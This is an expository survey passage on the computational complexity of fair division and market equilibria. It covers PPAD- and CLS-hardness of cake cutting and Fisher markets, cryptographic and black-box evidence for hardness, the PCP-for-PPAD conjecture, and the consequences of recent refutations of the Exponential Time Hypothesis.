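| Exchange, linear | none listed | PPAD-hard |

With separable piecewise-linear disutilities, each further unit of a chore can be more unpleasant than the one before. *Competitive Allocation of a Mixed Manna* proved this case PPAD-hard, even for approximate equilibria with polynomially small error. A local search proof like the one for linear disutilities would therefore put all of PPAD in PLS. In an exchange market, where agents start with chores instead of a fixed earning requirement, an equilibrium exists only under further conditions, whereas linear exchange markets for goods are easy to solve.

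When disutilities are smoothly curved, a problem can have both a potential function and irrational solutions. Kroer and colleagues study disutilities of the form (Σⱼ aⱼxⱼ^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ > 1 is the same for all agents. Equilibrium prices can be irrational here, so the problem is to find rational prices at which supply and demand differ by at most a given ε. This problem is CLS-complete for every fixed rational ρ > 1 when ε is given in binary.

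## What a PPAD-completeness result says about running time

Because PPAD-complete problems reduce to one another, a polynomial-time algorithm for contiguous envy-free cake cutting would yield polynomial-time algorithms for finding Nash equilibria and equilibria of SPLC markets. By December 2026, nobody had found such an algorithm or proved that none exists. A proof that none exists would also show that P ≠ NP, because if P equalled NP, we could solve every problem in TFNP, including those in PPAD, in polynomial time. We would build an answer bit by bit, checking at each step whether some valid answer starts with the bits chosen so far.

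Completeness also doesn't determine how much slower than polynomial an algorithm has to be, because reductions can enlarge their inputs. The reduction of Kawase and colleagues turns a game with s players into a cake-cutting problem with 32(s + 1)² agents. If someone proved that solving the games takes 2ˢ steps, the lower bound for 3,200 agents, which corresponds to nine players, would be only about 512 steps. The bound would still grow faster than any polynomial, but much more slowly than 2ⁿ for n agents.

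### Evidence from cryptography

Cryptography relies on problems whose random instances are assumed to be hard. If such a problem reduces to End-of-Line, then PPAD is hard under the same assumption. Many of these reductions start from a long computation that nobody knows how to shorten, and go through a problem called Sink-of-Verifiable-Line. Its input is a starting string, a circuit that computes the next string, and a circuit that checks whether a given string is the i-th in the sequence. The task is to find the T-th string, where T can be exponentially large.

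Repeated squaring is an example. Let M be the product of two large secret primes. We start with a number x and keep squaring it, each time keeping only the remainder on division by M. Without the primes, nobody knows a way to find the result y of T squarings that is much faster than doing them all. The checking circuit therefore needs a short proof that y is correct, which an interactive protocol provides:

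1. The prover states the number m that appears halfway, after T/2 squarings. There are now two claims, that T/2 squarings lead from x to m and from m to y.
2. The verifier picks a random number r. Both sides compute x′ = xʳm and y′ = mʳy, again modulo M, and combine the two claims into one, that T/2 squarings lead from x′ to y′.
3. They repeat this until only one squaring is left, which the verifier checks directly.

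For example, take M = 77, x = 2 and T = 4. Squaring x repeatedly gives 4, 16, 25 and 9, so m = 16 and y = 9. With r = 3 we get x′ = 51 and y′ = 58, and squaring 51 twice gives 60 and then 58, which equals y′. For suitable M, a false claim stays false for almost every r.

The Fiat–Shamir method removes the interaction by computing r with a hash function from the messages so far. The prover can then write down the whole proof, and anyone can check it. A cheating prover could try many false values of m until the hash gives an r that lets the false proof pass, so we have to assume that no efficient cheating prover succeeds.

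End-of-Line also needs a circuit for the previous node, but taking square roots modulo M is as hard as factoring M. A method of reversible computation due to Charles Bennett avoids this. Each node of the graph is now a small set of strings from the computation, and we may add or remove the i-th string only when the one before it is present. Every move can then be undone. With room for two strings, the path to the third string is

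{} → {1} → {1, 2} → {2} → {2, 3}.

With room for k strings, we can reach string number 2ᵏ − 1, so room for 100 strings is enough for about 10³⁰ squarings. The checking circuit turns any set containing a false string into an isolated node, so the path can end only at the T-th string. In the full construction, the strings also contain partly finished proofs, and a false proof that passes the check counts as an answer.

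*No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail* (Batziou, Hollender and colleagues, 2026) surveys the assumptions that imply hardness for PPAD. The table lists some of them.

| Year | Assumption | What it says |
|---|---|---|
| 2015, 2016 | Indistinguishability obfuscation, with one-way functions or permutations | we can rewrite programs so that nobody can tell apart two programs of equal size and behaviour |
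| 2019 | Repeated squaring, with an ideal hash function | there is no shortcut to the T-th square |
| 2021 | Learning with errors, even against subexponential attacks | it is hard to recover secret numbers from linear equations with small random errors |
| 2022 | Learning with errors against polynomial-time attacks, with repeated squaring | as above |
| 2026 | Short integer solution | it is hard to find a small whole-number solution to certain linear equations modulo a number |

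Nobody has proved any of these assumptions, but several are independent enough that one could fail while the others hold. If an assumption rules out subexponential attacks, a polynomial-time algorithm for cake cutting would break the underlying problem faster than cryptographers expect, though not necessarily in polynomial time.

Batziou and colleagues point out that all these results apply even to UEOPL, the subclass of PPAD for problems with a single path along which a potential rises. Because CLS contains UEOPL, the results are equally good evidence that linear chores markets are hard. But they are not evidence that PPAD-complete problems are harder than UEOPL-complete ones.

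The existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert, is a much weaker assumption than most of those in the table. Fleming, Göös and colleagues (2026) note in *TFNP in the Random Oracle Model* that nobody has derived the hardness of PPAD, or of any other standard class within TFNP, from one-way functions alone.

### Evidence from black-box algorithms

We can prove lower bounds without assumptions if we restrict how an algorithm can access its input. A black-box algorithm can evaluate a function at points of its choice but cannot inspect the circuit that computes it. Such an algorithm needs a number of evaluations exponential in d to find an approximate fixed point of a function on [0, 1]ᵈ. Anagnostides, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria*, credit this bound to a 1989 paper by Michael Hirsch, Papadimitriou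 and Stephen Vavasis and to later work by Aviad Rubinstein. The bound holds for randomised algorithms, and even when the required accuracy and the steepness of the function are constants. So no method that only evaluates the function, such as iterating it or searching a grid, can be fast on every input.

An algorithm that reads the circuit may do better. For example, anyone who recognises the earlier circuit that adds 1 to a binary number can name the end of its path at once. Stromquist's result about finite protocols for cake cutting has the same limitation.

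In November 2026, Fleming and colleagues proved a black-box hardness result for random PPAD instances. In their model, everyone can query the same random function, and the circuits of an End-of-Line instance may use it as a gate. They construct a distribution of PPAD instances that is easy to sample from, but on which any solver that makes polynomially many queries has a negligible chance of success, no matter how much it computes between queries. Together with an earlier result for PLS, this also gives hard instances for CLS. For UEOPL, however, they prove that polynomially many queries are enough if computation between queries is unlimited. Their PPAD result is therefore the first hardness result for the class that does not go through UEOPL. It remains open whether a standard cryptographic assumption can replace the random function, and black-box hardness does not generally carry over to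 explicit circuits.

### Hard inputs and typical inputs

PPAD-hardness concerns worst-case inputs, and the hard cakes of Kawase and colleagues are unusual. Each agent's density takes only the values λ and 2λ, and λ is at most 1 because the whole cake is worth 1. If we cut such a cake into n pieces of equal length, every agent values every piece at between λ/n and 2λ/n, so no agent's envy exceeds 1/n, no matter who gets which piece. Their proof turns a three-player game into a cake with 512 agents. Equal pieces leave envy of at most 0.002 on that cake, but the proof requires envy below about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵.

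This observation gives an approximation scheme for these cakes. If n is at least 1/ε, we cut equal pieces. Otherwise n is less than 1/ε, which is constant for fixed ε, and we can use the exact method that tries every order of the agents and every choice of breakpoints. But with ε = 1/100, this could mean trying all orders of 99 agents, so for small ε the scheme is efficient only in theory.

The cryptographic results apply only to random inputs from particular distributions. The chain of reductions turns these inputs into random cakes that are hard on average. These cakes encode squarings or secret keys, and there is no reason for land or time slots to resemble them.

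### How accuracy changes the problem

"Polynomial time" means different things depending on how the input gives ε. In binary, ε = 2⁻¹⁰⁰ takes about 100 bits, so a polynomial-time algorithm must run in time polynomial in log(1/ε). If we instead allow time polynomial in 1/ε, we can only achieve errors of the form 1/nᶜ in time polynomial in n. If ε is a constant, the running time can depend on it in any way.

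Kawase and colleagues prove hardness for ε of order n⁻⁴. Unless every problem in PPAD can be solved in polynomial time, this rules out algorithms whose running time is polynomial in both the input length and 1/ε, though there could still be a polynomial-time algorithm for each constant ε.

| Problem | Exact solution | Error of order 1/nᶜ | Constant error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cake cutting, listed densities | PPAD-complete | PPAD-complete | polynomial time above 1/4 |
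| Fisher market, SPLC utilities, slightly suboptimal bundles | PPAD-complete | PPAD-hard | PPAD-hard if small, polynomial time at 1/2 |
| Hylland–Zeckhauser | FIXP-complete | PPAD-complete | PPAD-hard if small, polynomial time above 0.0756 |
| Fisher market, linear chores | CLS-complete | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Nash equilibrium, two players | PPAD-complete | PPAD-complete | quasi-polynomial time |

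Quasi-polynomial time means roughly n^(log n) steps, which is more than any polynomial but far less than 2ⁿ.

A guarantee with constant error can also be too weak to be of much use. Goldberg and colleagues showed how to keep envy to at most 1/3 in polynomial time, and a moving knife is enough. The knife moves from left to right until some agent without a piece values the part since the last cut at 1/3. That agent stops the knife and takes the part, and the knife continues. When no remaining agent values the rest at 1/3, one of them takes it. If no agents remain, the last agent to stop the knife takes the rest too. An agent who stopped the knife values their own piece at 1/3 or more and any other piece at 2/3 or less, and an agent who didn't values every piece at 1/3 or less, so no agent's envy exceeds 1/3. But if ten agents have the same valuation, three get a third of the cake each and seven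 get nothing.

### The PCP theorem for PPAD

The hardness results for markets at constant error rely on a version of the generalized circuit problem in which a fraction δ of the gates may fail completely, while the rest must be correct to within an error of ε. Yakov Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein conjectured in 2016 that this version remains PPAD-hard for some positive constants ε and δ. They named the conjecture after the PCP theorem, which says that for some NP-hard problems, satisfying nearly all the constraints is as hard as satisfying all of them.

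The conjecture is not obvious, because allowing a few gates to fail can make a circuit easy to solve. In a single loop of 1,000 gates, we can choose any value for one variable and compute the others in turn, so at most one gate fails. In larger circuits, we can let some gates fail to break the rest into small parts. Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos use this idea to find explicit values of δ above which several versions of the problem can be solved in polynomial time. In a hard circuit, the loops must be so entangled that removing a small fraction of the gates cannot separate them.

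OpenAI proved the conjecture in *The PCP-for-PPAD conjecture: a quasilinear reduction*, a preprint dated 25 September 2026. According to Panageas and colleagues, it proves the original form of the conjecture, which asks for a quasilinear reduction, meaning that the circuit is longer than the End-of-Line instance only by logarithmic factors.

For Fisher markets, the theorem settles the case where the market clears exactly but each agent accepts a bundle worth at least 1 − δ times their best affordable one. Deligkas and colleagues had shown in a 2026 paper that the conjecture implies PPAD-hardness in this case for some constant δ > 0, even with equal budgets. They had also shown that any proof of hardness for constant δ in a broad class of Fisher markets would also prove the conjecture.

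Agents who accept slightly worse bundles can spend a little money on goods that are worthless to them. If many agents spend it on the same good, its price no longer encodes the right number and the corresponding gate fails. Deligkas and colleagues confirm that this is the obstacle by proving hardness at constant δ, without the conjecture, when agents may not spend on worthless goods.

Panageas and colleagues handle the same problem in Hylland–Zeckhauser markets. With N agents, the total waste is at most proportional to εN, and a part of the market fails only if at least a fixed amount of waste occurs in it or in nearby parts. The fraction of failing parts is therefore at most proportional to ε, which the PCP theorem allows. Combined with OpenAI's proof, this argument shows that finding an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-hard at some constant error, even if all values are 0, a or 1, for any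 fixed fraction a between 0 and 1.

The theorem does not give the same result for cakes. The approximation scheme above works on the cakes used in existing hardness proofs, so proving that constant envy is hard would require a different kind of cake.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

To go beyond "not polynomial", theorists often assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It states that, for some constant c > 0, no algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in 2^(cn) steps. OpenAI refuted it in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis Is False*, a preprint of 17 October 2026 that it revised on 25 October. As *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (2026) sets out, the algorithm counts the satisfying assignments of a formula with n variables and m clauses in

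(n + m)^O(1) · 2^O(n log log n / √(log n))

steps, and the factor log log n disappears if m is at most a constant times n. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed on 27 October with a separate refutation, which a computer has checked in the proof language Lean.

The speed-up is only theoretical. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses.

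Lower bounds that assume ETH are no longer justified, but most survive in a slightly weaker form. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) base them instead on the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990. It is equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any constant ε > 0, which the new algorithms do not contradict. If a polynomial-time reduction turns formulas of size s into inputs of size about sᵇ, the hypothesis rules out running times of 2^(L^(1/b−ε)) on inputs of length L. Bounds that depended on an extra logarithmic factor in the exponent lose that factor.

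In fair division, replacing ETH with the Satisfiability Hypothesis affects the lower bounds for the NP-hard variants. When the input fixes the order of the agents along the cake, the number of agents in the reduction from 3-SAT grows only linearly with the size of the formula. Under ETH, deciding whether an envy-free division exists would have taken at least 2^(cn) steps for n agents and some constant c > 0. The Satisfiability Hypothesis still rules out algorithms that run in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps.

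The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) has not given lower bounds on running time for PPAD-complete problems, because an ordinary reduction from 3-SAT to one of them would imply that NP equals co-NP. Such bounds instead rely on a separate assumption, ETH for PPAD, under which solving End-of-Line takes about 2ˢ steps for circuits of size s, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent.

The new algorithms come close to this bound. We can write the condition for a valid answer as a 3-SAT formula with a few variables and clauses per gate, and find an answer bit by bit. Applying OpenAI's algorithm to such formulas solves End-of-Line in 2^O(s/√(log s)) steps. This would refute a lower bound of 2^(cs), but the hypothesis allows for logarithmic factors, so it still stands.

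The best-known result that uses ETH for PPAD also stands. Under this assumption, *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* (Rubinstein, 2016) proved that, for some constant error, finding an approximate equilibrium in a game with n strategies per player takes n^(log^(1−o(1)) n) steps. This nearly matches the running time of the quasi-polynomial algorithm that Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta found. The games in the proof have about 2^√s strategies, so n^(log n) is about 2ˢ, the assumed running time for End-of-Line.

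One cryptographic result for PPAD, based on bilinear groups, did use ETH to obtain problems that take more than polynomial but at most quasi-polynomial time. The Satisfiability Hypothesis also implies that such problems exist. An example is 3-SAT with (log L)² variables in an input padded to length L.

### What remains feasible

Exact cake cutting with piecewise-constant densities remains feasible when the number of agents is fixed. For any number of agents, Siddharth Barman and Pooja Kulkarni lowered the guaranteed envy from 1/3 to 1/4 + o(1) in 2023, where o(1) is a term that shrinks to 0. Kawase and colleagues report that Barman and Kulkarni also gave an algorithm that achieves an envy of at most ε in time polynomial in n and 1/ε when the n agents have at most εn − 1 different valuations. With 100 agents and ε = 0.1, the agents can have up to nine different valuations.

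Fisher markets with SPLC utilities also become easier when the number of agents or the number of goods is fixed. Deligkas and colleagues cite a polynomial-time algorithm that finds exact equilibria in this case. For markets of any size, maximising the product of the agents' values is a convex problem. Suitable prices then clear the market exactly and leave every agent with at least half the value of their best affordable bundle. For linear chores, an exact algorithm exists when the disutilities have rank two.

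When each agent is assigned one good by lottery, we can relax envy-freeness and keep Pareto-optimality. Panageas and colleagues point to a polynomial-time method that finds an exactly Pareto-optimal lottery in which no agent values another's lottery at more than 2 + ε times their own. It also maximises a product of values.

If an exact equilibrium is necessary in a larger market, pivoting methods such as Lemke's algorithm are worth trying. Their paths can be exponentially long in the worst case, but they were short in Garg and Vazirani's tests. Those tests used small random markets, so they are weak evidence about markets with thousands of agents or with real preferences, which are not random.
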